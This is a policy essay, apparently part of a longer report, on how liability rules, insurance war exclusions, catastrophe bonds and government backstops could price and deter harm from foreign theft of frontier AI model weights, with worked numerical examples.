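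The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards honest answers when nobody can check them. Each expert might say whether the yearly chance of a theft exceeds 3% and predict how many of the others will say yes. If the experts predict that 30% will say yes and 45% do, everyone who said yes earns a bonus because that answer was more common than predicted. People who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so experts can expect to earn the most by answering honestly if most others do too. Developers would gain from understating the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee. The method cannot correct a mistake that most experts share, and Trout acknowledges that it needs more testing.

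The fee would also have to depend on how well each developer guards its weights. Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees, which rose with a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no other reason to be careful. His own fee would rise with the computing power used in training, which would do just as little for weight security unless the survey also assessed that security. If the agency put the hypothetical developer's risk at 3% instead of 5% without the extra security, and at 2.4% instead of 4% with it, the fee would still fall by $300 million and the developer would buy the security. If the agency could not tell the two levels of security apart, the fee would be the same either way and the developer would not buy it, even if the average fee were correct.

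*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists measurement among the difficulties of taxing AI, along with leakage, in which an activity moves to escape a tax. A charge that covered only American data centres could push copies of the weights into countries where they are easier to steal.

Private investors could also help set a price on the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. A court award could trigger the payout, which would be accurate but slow, or a measurable event could trigger it sooner. Safer developers would pay less interest. But by the article's estimate, each of five developers would pay only about $10 million a year at first, so even eliminating that payment would not justify spending $300 million on security.

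### Data that would make the losses measurable

The most basic missing fact is the number of thefts. A legislature could collect it by extending the narrow reporting duty in California's SB 53 to every theft. The reports could be confidential, but they would need to give the date, the model version and the results of the developer's tests for dangerous abilities.

Agencies that collect reports of cyberattacks could ask victims to record repair costs, lost income and customers' losses separately, and to note any evidence that the attackers used AI. These records would show how much of the harm the economic loss rule excludes. To estimate what attackers could have done without the theft, testers could run the same tests of hacking and biological knowledge on each new published model as they ran on the stolen one. The date when a published model first matched the stolen one would then replace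 the four-month average.

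## Whether insurers could cover and price the risk

Liability insurance can pay the victims of a stolen model only if an insurer sells a policy that covers theft by a foreign state. Business policies have long excluded losses from war, and since 2023 many cyber policies have also excluded some or all attacks by states.

### The NotPetya disputes

The main test of the older war exclusions came from NotPetya, the malware that spread from Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017. It infected more than 40,000 computers at the drug maker Merck, which had $1.75 billion of property insurance above a $150 million deductible. Most of Merck's insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultant had concluded that people working for Russia had very likely organised the attack.

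In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ruled for Merck against eight insurers that were still contesting about $699 million. The insurers argued that "hostile" in the policy exclusion described any government action that showed ill will. The court replied that courts read exclusions narrowly, that an insurer must prove an exclusion applies, and that this one required military action. It found that courts had applied similar clauses only in a clear war or concerted military action. It did not decide whether Russia was responsible for the cyberattack, and it declined to say which other cyberattacks the clause might exclude.

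The law firm Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?* criticizes the earlier trial ruling, arguing that the judge ignored the meaning of "hostile" and relied on cases older than the internet. New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the insurers' appeal in January 2024, but the parties settled just before the argument, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reports. They did not disclose the terms, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

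The snack maker Mondelez sued Zurich American over a NotPetya claim of more than $100 million, after the malware damaged 1,700 of Mondelez's servers and 24,000 of its laptops (Cybersecurity Dive). Zurich's exclusion applied even if another cause contributed to the loss (reproduced in Masters, 2022). The case went to trial in Illinois, but the companies settled on the day the trial was due to end (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*). The New Jersey appeals ruling is therefore the main precedent, but courts in other states need not follow it.

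A developer whose policy has an old war exclusion could cite that ruling, because an intelligence service quietly copying a file in peacetime is even further from military action than NotPetya was. But Merck and Mondelez claimed for damage to their own computers, whereas a developer would need liability insurance to pay other people's claims. Insurers have also rewritten their clauses. The trial judge in Merck's case had criticised them for leaving the wording almost unchanged for years although they knew that states carried out cyberattacks.

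### Which event the newer clauses exclude

Lloyd's is the London marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates sell insurance. In August 2022 it told syndicates to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. The rule took effect on 31 March 2023, according to Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023). Turk, the chief underwriting officer of Lloyd's, explains in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) that syndicates have some choice of wording. The strictest permitted type of clause excludes every state-backed cyberattack, while others exclude only those that form part of a war or seriously impair a country. Turk adds that not every attack by a state threatens many policyholders at once.

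The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, publishes model policy clauses. The strictest, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), excludes any liability arising from a "cyber operation", which includes a state's use of a computer to copy information. A state's theft of weights fits that definition. The clause would therefore exclude the developer's liability to victims of a later attack, even if that attack involved no hacking and no state, because the liability arises from the theft.

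The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3*, also dated January 2023, defines a cyber operation in the same way but excludes fewer. It excludes an operation only if it is part of a war or the immediate preparation for one, or has a "major detrimental impact" on a country's security, its defence or, by disrupting an essential service, its functioning. The association's older *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, from November 2021, does not mention copying. Under that wording, a theft that left the original files untouched would probably not count as a cyber operation, though a later attack might.

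| Theft and later attack | No. 1 (2023) | No. 3 (2023) | No. 4 (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state copies a model and uses it to hack one company in peacetime | Excluded | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| A state copies a model and gives it to criminals, who poison one town's water | Excluded | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| A state copies a model and shuts down a country's power grid in peacetime | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
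| Criminals copy a model and sell it to a state, which uses it in a war | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

"Covered" here means only that this clause would not prevent payment. Under No. 3, an insurer could also argue that the theft itself had badly damaged national security, even before anyone used the model. If that argument succeeded, the developer would lose its cover in the first two cases too. The insurer's best evidence would be a government statement that the theft had gravely damaged the country's defences.

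The 2021 clause relies mainly on the government of the country where the affected computer is to say who was responsible. Until that government decides, the insurer may draw its own reasonable conclusion and need not pay. If the government takes too long or never names anyone, the insurer must prove its case with other evidence, as it would under Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023). The 2023 model clauses dropped the pause in payment. Under these clauses, the insurer and customer must consider any "objectively reasonable evidence", including an official accusation, and the insurer still bears the burden of proof.

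A stolen model makes this harder because the theft and the attack may happen in different countries. If hackers copied a model in California and someone used it to attack a German hospital, the American government might name the thief while the German government said nothing about the attacker. Under No. 1, an insurer that could prove who was behind the theft would not need to identify the attacker.

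### What developers can buy today

Insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. More than 60 insurance groups have applied to do so. By April 2026, American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS is a Washington research organisation, and Fathom, which sponsored the report, developed one of the policy proposals it recommends. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would seem to include claims arising from a thief's use of a stolen model.

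An insurer may obtain approval for the exclusion and not use it. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use the exclusion. The filings show that insurers want the option to withdraw cover, but so far they are weaker evidence of how many customers have lost it.

The leading developers have little insurance compared with the harm a stolen model could do. CSIS cites a 2025 press report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That would pay 0.6% of the hypothetical developer's $50 billion liability. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, but these would leave the risk with the developer. Specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million of cover per customer.

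It is too early to tell how the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 have affected the market. CSIS describes the insurers' reaction as "once again exclusion" and notes that Verisk, whose subsidiary writes standard American policy forms, was drafting exclusions for AI agents. But Verisk confirmed this on 10 July, six days before Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems, so the drafting was not a reaction to that case. A July report by the insurance start-up AIUC and others estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that neither mentioned them nor priced the risk. After the break-ins, companies also learned that policies defining a "user" as an employee or contractor might not cover an agent's actions.

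Trout bases his estimate of the most that commercial insurers could provide on the largest policies he could find. Airlines and nuclear operators have single policies in the low billions, and some companies hold several. He concludes that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of coverage in total. That limit is for familiar risks that insurers have studied for decades. They might sell only about $500 million of coverage against AI catastrophes.

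The cyber insurance market could not easily absorb a $20 billion claim. Abraham and Sharkey put annual cyber premiums in the United States at $16.6 billion, which is less than that one claim. Other kinds of insurance could share the loss, since American property and casualty insurers hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus, but they also need that money for hurricanes, fires and car accidents.

### What the invented developer would pay

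An insurer starts with the pure premium, which is the amount it expects to pay in claims, and then adds its costs and profit. A 5% yearly chance of a $20 billion claim gives a pure premium of $1 billion. The last column below assumes that the developer's extra security always removes a fifth of the risk and that the insurer passes on the full saving.

| Yearly chance of a $20 billion claim | Pure premium, millions of dollars | Discount for extra security, millions of dollars |
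|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 40 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 400 |

The extra security costs $300 million a year. The discount would justify buying it if the chance of a theft were 10%. At 5% or 1%, the discount and the developer's own savings together would not justify it unless the developer also faced liability above the policy's limit.

If an insurer cannot tell whether the true chance of a loss is 1% or 10%, it does not know whether to charge $200 million or $2 billion. A cautious insurer will charge near the top of that range. A developer that believes the chance is 1% will then refuse to buy, unless the law requires it to.

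Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars against AI catastrophes. At the same rate, a $20 billion policy would cost $1.2 billion to $2 billion a year. Ordinary cyber insurance usually costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, which would be $10 million to $100 million for a policy of that size. The insurers' prices were for cover against more than theft, so they can't be used to estimate the chance that a state will steal a model.

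The insurer also needs money in reserve. It might have to pay $20 billion in its first year after collecting only $1 billion in premiums, so it would need another $19 billion. If investors wanted an extra return of 5% a year (an illustrative figure) for putting that money at risk, the premium would rise by $950 million, nearly doubling. An insurer usually reduces this expense by using the same reserves to back many unrelated risks. Because there are only a few frontier developers, it would have to find those other risks outside the AI industry.

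### Whether insurers make their customers more secure

Even a policy that pays out may do little to prevent thefts. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance did little to improve security, partly because of the crude pricing described earlier. According to CSIS's summary of their work, insurers also enforced their security requirements inconsistently and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to finance further attacks.

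Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reached a similar conclusion about insurance more generally in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Trout lists the failures that such critics have documented, including underpricing risks to win customers and encouraging them to comply superficially or hide information. These case studies show that insurers can fail to improve safety, but do not measure how often they do.

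Some statistics, however, link particular security measures to fewer incidents. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its customers' answers to a security questionnaire with its records of cyber claims. Companies that used automated tools to lock down their systems' settings were nearly six times less likely to suffer an incident than those that did not. Companies with multifactor login were 1.4 times less likely to suffer one, provided that it protected all the important ways into their systems.

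Insurers commonly ask for the controls in that study, so the study suggests that their demands are sensible. It does not show that the demands made anyone safer, since careful companies might have adopted the controls anyway and may differ from careless ones in other ways. A better test would compare similar companies before and after an insurer began to require a control from some of them. The study also dealt mostly with ordinary attacks, and a control that stops a criminal gang may not stop a leading intelligence service.

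Insurers' improving results are weak evidence too. The insurer Beazley's cyber loss ratio, the share of premiums it pays out in claims, fell from 69% at the end of 2021 to 49% in a 2022 report, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Average cyber insurance rates rose 54% over roughly the same period. If Beazley had raised its prices by that much and paid the same claims, its ratio would have fallen to about 45%, so the ratio could have improved without its customers becoming any safer. The same article reports that some insurers cancelled the policies of customers who failed to meet security standards, which at least shows that insurers can enforce their conditions when cover is scarce.

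The specialised insurer that Trout proposes might do better, but no comparable insurer has tried to protect a company's files from a foreign state, so its chance of success is unknown.

### Insuring against an opponent who adapts

Unlike lightning, thieves look for the weakest target, so one AI developer's better security can increase the risk to the others. Suppose that five developers each face a 5% yearly chance of theft, and one buys extra security. Its chance falls to 4%, but thieves turn to the other four, whose chances rise to 5.25% each. An insurer covering all five would still expect an average of one theft every four years.

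An insurer that covered only one developer would offer it a discount for better security, even if thieves then turned to other developers and those developers' insurers paid for the additional thefts. The single industry-wide insurer that Trout favours would notice this shift and have a reason to raise every developer's security together. Whether thieves can switch targets depends on what they want. If only one developer has a model that can design pathogens, guarding that model well may prevent the theft entirely.

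Past claims are also a poor guide to future losses when attackers adapt. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that the time between a software flaw being disclosed and attackers first using it fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. An insurer that based its prices on 2018 data would have assumed that customers had far longer to install a fix. CSIS adds that insurers have relied on sophisticated attacks being expensive, and that AI agents may soon make them cheap.

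Attackers can also strike many places at once. NotPetya reached at least 64 countries through one company's software updates. If the five leading developers all relied on the same vulnerable program, a state might copy models from all of them in a week. If each developer had a $20 billion policy, their insurers could owe $100 billion, about a tenth of the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers. Covering more developers would not spread that risk, because they could all suffer losses at once.

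### Government backstops

Governments sometimes promise to pay losses that private insurers cannot. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and commits the federal government to paying part of the claims after a large attack. Congress last renewed the act in 2019, and it runs until 31 December 2027.

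The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, certifies an act of terrorism. The act must be violent or dangerous to people, property or infrastructure, and must aim to coerce the public or influence the government. With narrow exceptions, it must also cause damage in the United States. The Treasury does not appear to have certified any attack since the programme began.

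Copying a model would not meet this test by itself. A later attack on the power grid might, if the attacking state wanted to frighten the public, but a secret attack on a bank's encryption probably would not. The programme does not cover professional liability insurance, and it shares only losses that a policy already covers. If the developer's cyber policy excluded every operation by a state, the government would have no insured loss to share.

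Suppose a stolen-model attack did qualify and the developer's insurer owed $20 billion. An insurer pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums from the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the rest. If those premiums were $5 billion, the insurer would pay the first $1 billion and 20% of the remaining $19 billion, or $4.8 billion in total. If the risk of such an attack were 5% a year, the insurer's expected yearly loss would fall from $1 billion to $240 million.

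The insurer would then save only $48 million a year, instead of $200 million, if the developer bought the extra security, so it would have much less reason to demand that security. The insurer pays nothing in advance for the government's promise. The Treasury can recover some of the money later through surcharges on business policies, but most of the people paying them would have nothing to do with AI. According to CSIS, AIUC's July report similarly warned that the programme works as a subsidy and may have encouraged people to take less care.

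In September 2022 the US Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency asked for comments on a separate federal backstop for catastrophic losses to critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, but Congress does not appear to have created one by December 2026. For AI, CSIS proposes federal cover for losses that exceed private insurance and an industry fund, following the model used for nuclear accidents. AIUC's report suggests about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

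CSIS proposes collecting data on AI incidents first, so that Congress would have evidence when it set the backstop's terms. It also proposes defining in advance which disasters would qualify, to avoid another dispute like Merck's. However, its proposed definition refers to a "foundation model failure", meaning a failure of a general-purpose AI model. A stolen model that did what the thief wanted would not have failed, so a backstop for thefts would need different wording.

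The risk-based fee that Trout would have the government charge, which he describes as effectively a Pigouvian tax, would make developers pay for their own backstop. If the invented developer bought $20 billion of private insurance and the government covered the other $30 billion, its pure premiums would be:

| Layer of cover | Present security, millions of dollars a year | With extra security | Saving |
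|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Government insurance | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Total | 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 |

The private discount alone would not cover the $300 million cost of the extra security, but the government's would just cover it. This assumes that the government can measure each developer's security and resists pressure to charge everyone too little. The federal flood insurance programme undercharged many homeowners for decades, and in 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt. A few large AI companies might lobby for similar treatment.

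### How to tell whether the risk is insurable

Insurers would have to wait a long time for enough claims to price the risk. Observing five developers for ten years provides 50 developer-years of experience. If each developer had a 10% chance of a theft each year, and thefts were independent, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only 0.5%. With a yearly chance of 5%, it would be about 8%, and with 1%, about 61%. Ten years without a reported theft would therefore make a 10% risk very unlikely and cast doubt on 5%. But this works only if developers discover and report every theft, and the risk may change long before the ten years are over.

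Insurers could learn faster by hiring skilled intruders to attack several developers under the same conditions. If developers with stronger defences consistently took longer to breach, insurers would have some basis for charging them less. If the intruders succeeded about equally often against every developer, insurers could still charge developers more for holding more dangerous models, but would have no basis for a security discount. Intelligence agencies could help by telling insurers in confidence whether the intruders' methods resembled those of foreign intelligence services.

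The clearest evidence that insurers could cover this risk would be a policy, sold by an independent insurer, that covered liability for harm done with stolen weights, explicitly applied when the thief was a state, and had a limit in the billions. Lloyd's already allows syndicates to sell separate cover for cyberattacks carried out as part of a war, provided that the wording is clear, so its rules need not prevent such a policy. If several insurers competed to renew the policy after a serious theft, that would show they could bear the loss. They would also show that they could reward better security if they lowered their prices when a developer passed a harder security test.

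## Whether liability would change behaviour when security cannot stop a state

The hypothetical developer discussed so far could always buy better security. But some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that no defence would seriously hinder a leading state. Even if they are right, liability can still affect how many dangerous models developers train, how many copies they keep and how long they keep them.

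### Care and activity

Economists distinguish the care level, which is how carefully someone does a risky activity, from the activity level, which is how much of it they do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that when the victims are strangers, negligence controls only the care level, while strict liability controls both. Under negligence, a careful driver owes an injured pedestrian nothing, so he decides how far to drive by considering only his own enjoyment, although every mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, he pays for the harm he causes even if he was careful, so he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the harm he can expect to cause.

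Liability rules affect how much businesses sell by changing their prices. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers don't pay for the pedestrians they injure, so fares are too low and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected harm to pedestrians, and people take fewer. AI developers are in the same position, because they sell a service whose accidents can hurt people who never bought it.

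Shavell assumed that courts judge care correctly, and he ignored the limits that rules on causation place on liability. He also found a problem when victims can protect themselves. For example, a bank that expects full compensation for a broken code has less reason to replace it. Both sides would have the right incentive about how much to do only if each bore the whole loss, and no liability rule can arrange that. Strict liability is the better choice if restraining the injurer matters more than restraining the victim. It probably does for a stolen model that helps to poison people, but this is less clear for one that attacks banks.

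### A developer with no affordable defence

Suppose that no precaution the developer can afford brings the chance of a theft below 5% a year. A theft would still cost outsiders $50 billion, so their expected loss is $2.5 billion a year. The developer makes $2 billion a year from keeping the model, after allowing for its own expected losses. The table shows the yearly gain from keeping the model, in millions of dollars, as the facts change:

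| Facts | Developer's gain under negligence | Developer's gain under strict liability | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2,000 | −500 | −500 |
| Developer has only $20 billion in assets | 2,000 | 1,000 | −500 |
| Public gains another $3 billion a year | 2,000 | −500 | 2,500 |
| Both changes | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care keeps the model in every case, including the two in which society would be better off without it. Under strict liability, it rightly stops in the first case. If it has only $20 billion in assets, however, it expects to pay just $1 billion a year in damages and keeps the model. It would need more than $40 billion in assets for strict liability to make it stop. When the public gains $3 billion from the model, strict liability makes the developer stop when it should continue. In the last row, strict liability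 gives the right result only because these two errors cancel out, and the victims of a theft would still have $30 billion in uncompensated losses.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues for combining strict liability with a subsidy when an activity benefits the public, and Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes. In the third row, any subsidy above $500 million a year would keep the model running. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could calculate the benefits of such a general technology. If a government could not tell whether the public benefit was $200 million or $3 billion, it would not know whether to pay the subsidy.

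### Ways of doing less

A developer can reduce its activity less drastically than by giving up the model, for example by running it in fewer data centres. Suppose it uses ten, each of which adds half a percentage point to the chance of a theft. With five, the chance would be 2.5%, but slower service would reduce the yearly profit to $1.5 billion. Under negligence the developer keeps all ten, because they earn it $500 million more. Under strict liability it closes five, because ten would lose $500 million a year after expected liability payments, while five would earn $250 million after an expected payment of $1.25 billion. Keeping fewer copies at each site could also reduce the risk.

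A developer can also delay training a dangerous model, since defences may improve. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It did so without a strict liability rule, so such a rule would matter more for less cautious companies.

Deleting old weights prevents their theft and may sacrifice almost no revenue. Anthropic, however, promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Storing old weights offline would remove much of the risk of theft. Most old models also become less attractive to thieves once models with published weights match them. Deletion therefore matters most for a model with an unusual dangerous ability, such as designing pathogens.

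The developer could instead remove that ability, for example by leaving certain biological research out of the training data. A thief might train it back in, but that would take data, time and expertise. If some customers needed the ability, the developer could keep one specialised version at a single site and run the ordinary version everywhere else.

### Whether negligence can reach the decision to build

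Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether courts can ask in a negligence case if a developer should have built its model at all. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) compares the developer to someone whose SUV hits a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to ask only whether AI companies used well-established safety techniques. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that where no known precaution would have prevented the harm, "negligence doctrine has no purchase".

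Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong as a matter of law. Releasing a model despite a large remaining danger can be described as too much activity or as too little care, and he finds the second description more natural. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

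He accepts that judges sometimes refuse to consider such claims. But he thinks they do so partly because society accepts the risks of driving, whereas it does not accept the release of an AI system known to be dangerous. Jury instructions also do not distinguish care from activity. In the lawsuits he found over a model's dangerous behaviour, every AI developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour.

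Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about doctrine, but his examples fit theft poorly. They concern products that hurt people when used as sold, whereas a stolen model may have served its customers perfectly. Lord Reid's remark did not help the injured woman in *Bolton*, who lost because balls so rarely left the ground. To find the hypothetical developer negligent for keeping its model, a jury would have to decide that the danger of theft outweighed all the model's benefits to its users, even though every rival kept a similar one. A jury would more readily find negligence in a narrower choice, such as sending a tenth copy to a site that hardly needed it. Negligence law would then govern only the parts of the activity that a court was willing to examine.

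If courts could weigh the whole decision accurately, negligence would do better than strict liability, because courts applying it would take the public's $3 billion into account. But they would need reliable figures for the benefits and the chance of a theft, which nobody has.

### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a developer is near insolvency. In his example, a developer can release a model in either of two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage if the developer had chosen the cautious way and $5 trillion if it had chosen the more profitable way. If the developer has less than $1 trillion, it would lose everything in either disaster, so under strict liability it chooses the more profitable way. Under negligence, the cautious choice might convince a jury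 that the developer had taken reasonable care, which would save the company. The company's lawyers could use that argument to persuade managers to adopt better safeguards.

In a second example, he gives a developer with $5 billion in assets a choice of three safety regimes against a $200 billion catastrophe. The costs and probabilities below are his, and the last column adds the damages the developer would expect to pay under strict liability:

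| Safety regime | Cost, millions of dollars | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected damages, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, which costs it $60 million in total. If courts reliably excused developers that had the advanced regime, it would choose that instead, for $50 million. Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but his figures do not support this. The comprehensive regime costs $200 million, twice what the developer would expect to lose by doing nothing. If a court required it, the developer would rather risk bankruptcy, even though the regime would save society far more than it cost.

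A negligence rule therefore makes a firm near insolvency more careful only when a fairly cheap precaution works. If no such precaution can stop a state, the only further caution a jury could reward is the firm scaling back its activity. In a formal model of liability for AI products, Chen et al. find that liability cannot bring about fully efficient research into reducing extreme risks, and that regulation limiting those risks can do better.

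### What the leading developers could pay

When Trout asked in mid-2025 which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, Anthropic was a doubtful case. He put its annualised revenue at about $2 billion and its value at about $60 billion. By 30 June 2026 it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that only two non-bank companies held more cash. Anthropic could now pay $20 billion six times over, or the invented developer's $50 billion.

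Anthropic has promised much of its future money to suppliers of computing power. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts its commitments at $441 billion, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts them at more than $500 billion over a decade, much of which it must pay whether or not it uses the computers. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of $807 billion, which includes conditional deals. If revenue stopped growing and a theft followed, victims would have to compete with these suppliers for whatever money was left. Suppose a bankrupt developer had $100 billion left and owed suppliers $500 billion and victims $50 billion. If all ranked equally, each would receive about 18 cents on the dollar, so the victims would get about $9 billion. They would get more if the suppliers could rent the computers to someone else, because that would reduce the suppliers' claims.

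OpenAI's position is less clear. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that it is not expected to sell shares to the public until 2027, and Mint reports that its losses deepened in the second quarter of 2026. Trout's judgement that it might have to ask investors for the money still seems reasonable. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could pay $20 billion in 2025 and nothing suggests that this has changed, although Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion from investors, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Small developers probably still could not pay that much. Inability to pay is therefore a weaker objection to strict liability than it was in 2025, at least for losses in the tens of billions, though no developer could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.

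A rich company could also limit its liability by putting its most dangerous models in a subsidiary with few assets. The Future of Life Institute's model bill tries to prevent this by counting anyone who controls a developer through day-to-day authority over its models as a developer too. It exempts passive investors.

### Evidence from other industries

Companies have used small firms to avoid liability before, which changed who did the dangerous work without necessarily reducing it. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability for slow-acting hazards, such as chemicals that cause cancer, had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

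American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed lawsuits for the fall. In 1994 Congress barred most claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and by 2000 shipments had recovered to almost 3,000. Expensive fuel, recessions and a glut of used planes also hurt sales, so the figures do not show how much of the fall was due to liability. Ramakrishnan quotes the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that vaccine research flourished and new vaccines appeared after Congress shielded manufacturers.

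The aircraft and vaccine industries suggest that heavy liability can reduce activity, including useful activity. They are imperfect guides to weight theft, because manufacturers mostly paid for injuries to people who used their products. No study appears to have measured how liability affects what a company keeps when a foreign state might steal it.

### Hiding thefts or not looking for them

Strict liability can restrain the hypothetical developer only if victims can trace enough of the harm to it. If they could trace only half, its expected payment would fall from $2.5 billion to $1.25 billion a year, and it would keep the model. Victims would have to trace at least 80% of the harm for giving up the model to make sense.

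This gives the developer a reason to avoid finding out about thefts. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes the problem worse, because evidence linking a company to the harm then becomes more costly to the company. Kierans and colleagues reply that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. That is a good answer under negligence, where records can prove the developer was careful. Under strict liability, records cannot excuse the developer, though they might protect it from punitive damages.

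A duty to report thefts would help, but the penalty for breaking it might have to be tens of billions of dollars, far above California's maximum of $1 million. Suppose that a developer discovers a theft before the thief has used the model. If it stays silent, the harm will be $50 billion and there is an even chance that nobody will trace the harm to the developer, so it expects to pay $25 billion. If a warning gave people time to prepare and reduced the harm to $20 billion, the developer would choose to report, even though it would have to pay in full. If the warning reduced the harm only to $40 billion, the developer would stay silent unless the penalty for being caught, on top of damages, exceeded $30 billion.

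The threat of prosecution may work better on the people who decide whether to report. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief for concealing a data breach from federal regulators. Protecting employees who report thefts also makes thefts harder to conceal. Neither measure helps if nobody looks for thefts, so companies with a duty to report also need a duty to keep access logs and let outsiders inspect them.

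### Publishing the weights or moving abroad

A developer can also make harm harder to trace by publishing its weights. Ramakrishnan points out that a company's own service can record who used a model for what, whereas victims of an attack with a published model may be unable to prove which model was used. Under negligence, the developer would have to weigh this advantage against the risk that a jury would call publication careless, a risk that strict liability removes. The model bill's five-year liability for published models would not remove the advantage, because victims would still have to identify the model. Commercial interests are a stronger restraint. The invented developer would give up most of its $2 billion a year by publishing, so the temptation to publish is greatest for companies that make their money in other ways.

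Moving headquarters would do little to help a developer avoid liability under the bill, which applies if the harm affects a resident of the state or if anyone there could buy or use the model. Read literally, the bill could also cover victims in other states, though a court might refuse to apply one state's law that far. To avoid liability, a developer would have to give up its American customers and keep its assets out of reach of American courts. Moving copies of the weights to countries with weaker security would also be unwise, because theft would be more likely and the developer would pay for the harm wherever the theft took place.

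### Rivals who face no liability

A foreign rival with no American customers or assets could ignore an American judgment. If the hypothetical developer withdrew its model and such a rival ran an equally dangerous one with the same chance of theft, outsiders would still face an expected loss of $2.5 billion a year. Withdrawing a model protects people only if it reduces the number of dangerous models that thieves can reach or delays the arrival of such models.

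Fear of falling behind may also outweigh the prospect of damages. Trout thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

An expected liability of $2.5 billion would also be small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Understanding AI puts that revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year. The liability would be less than 4% of that, and the company could recover it by raising its prices slightly. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah, and investors kept funding it because they expected much larger profits later.

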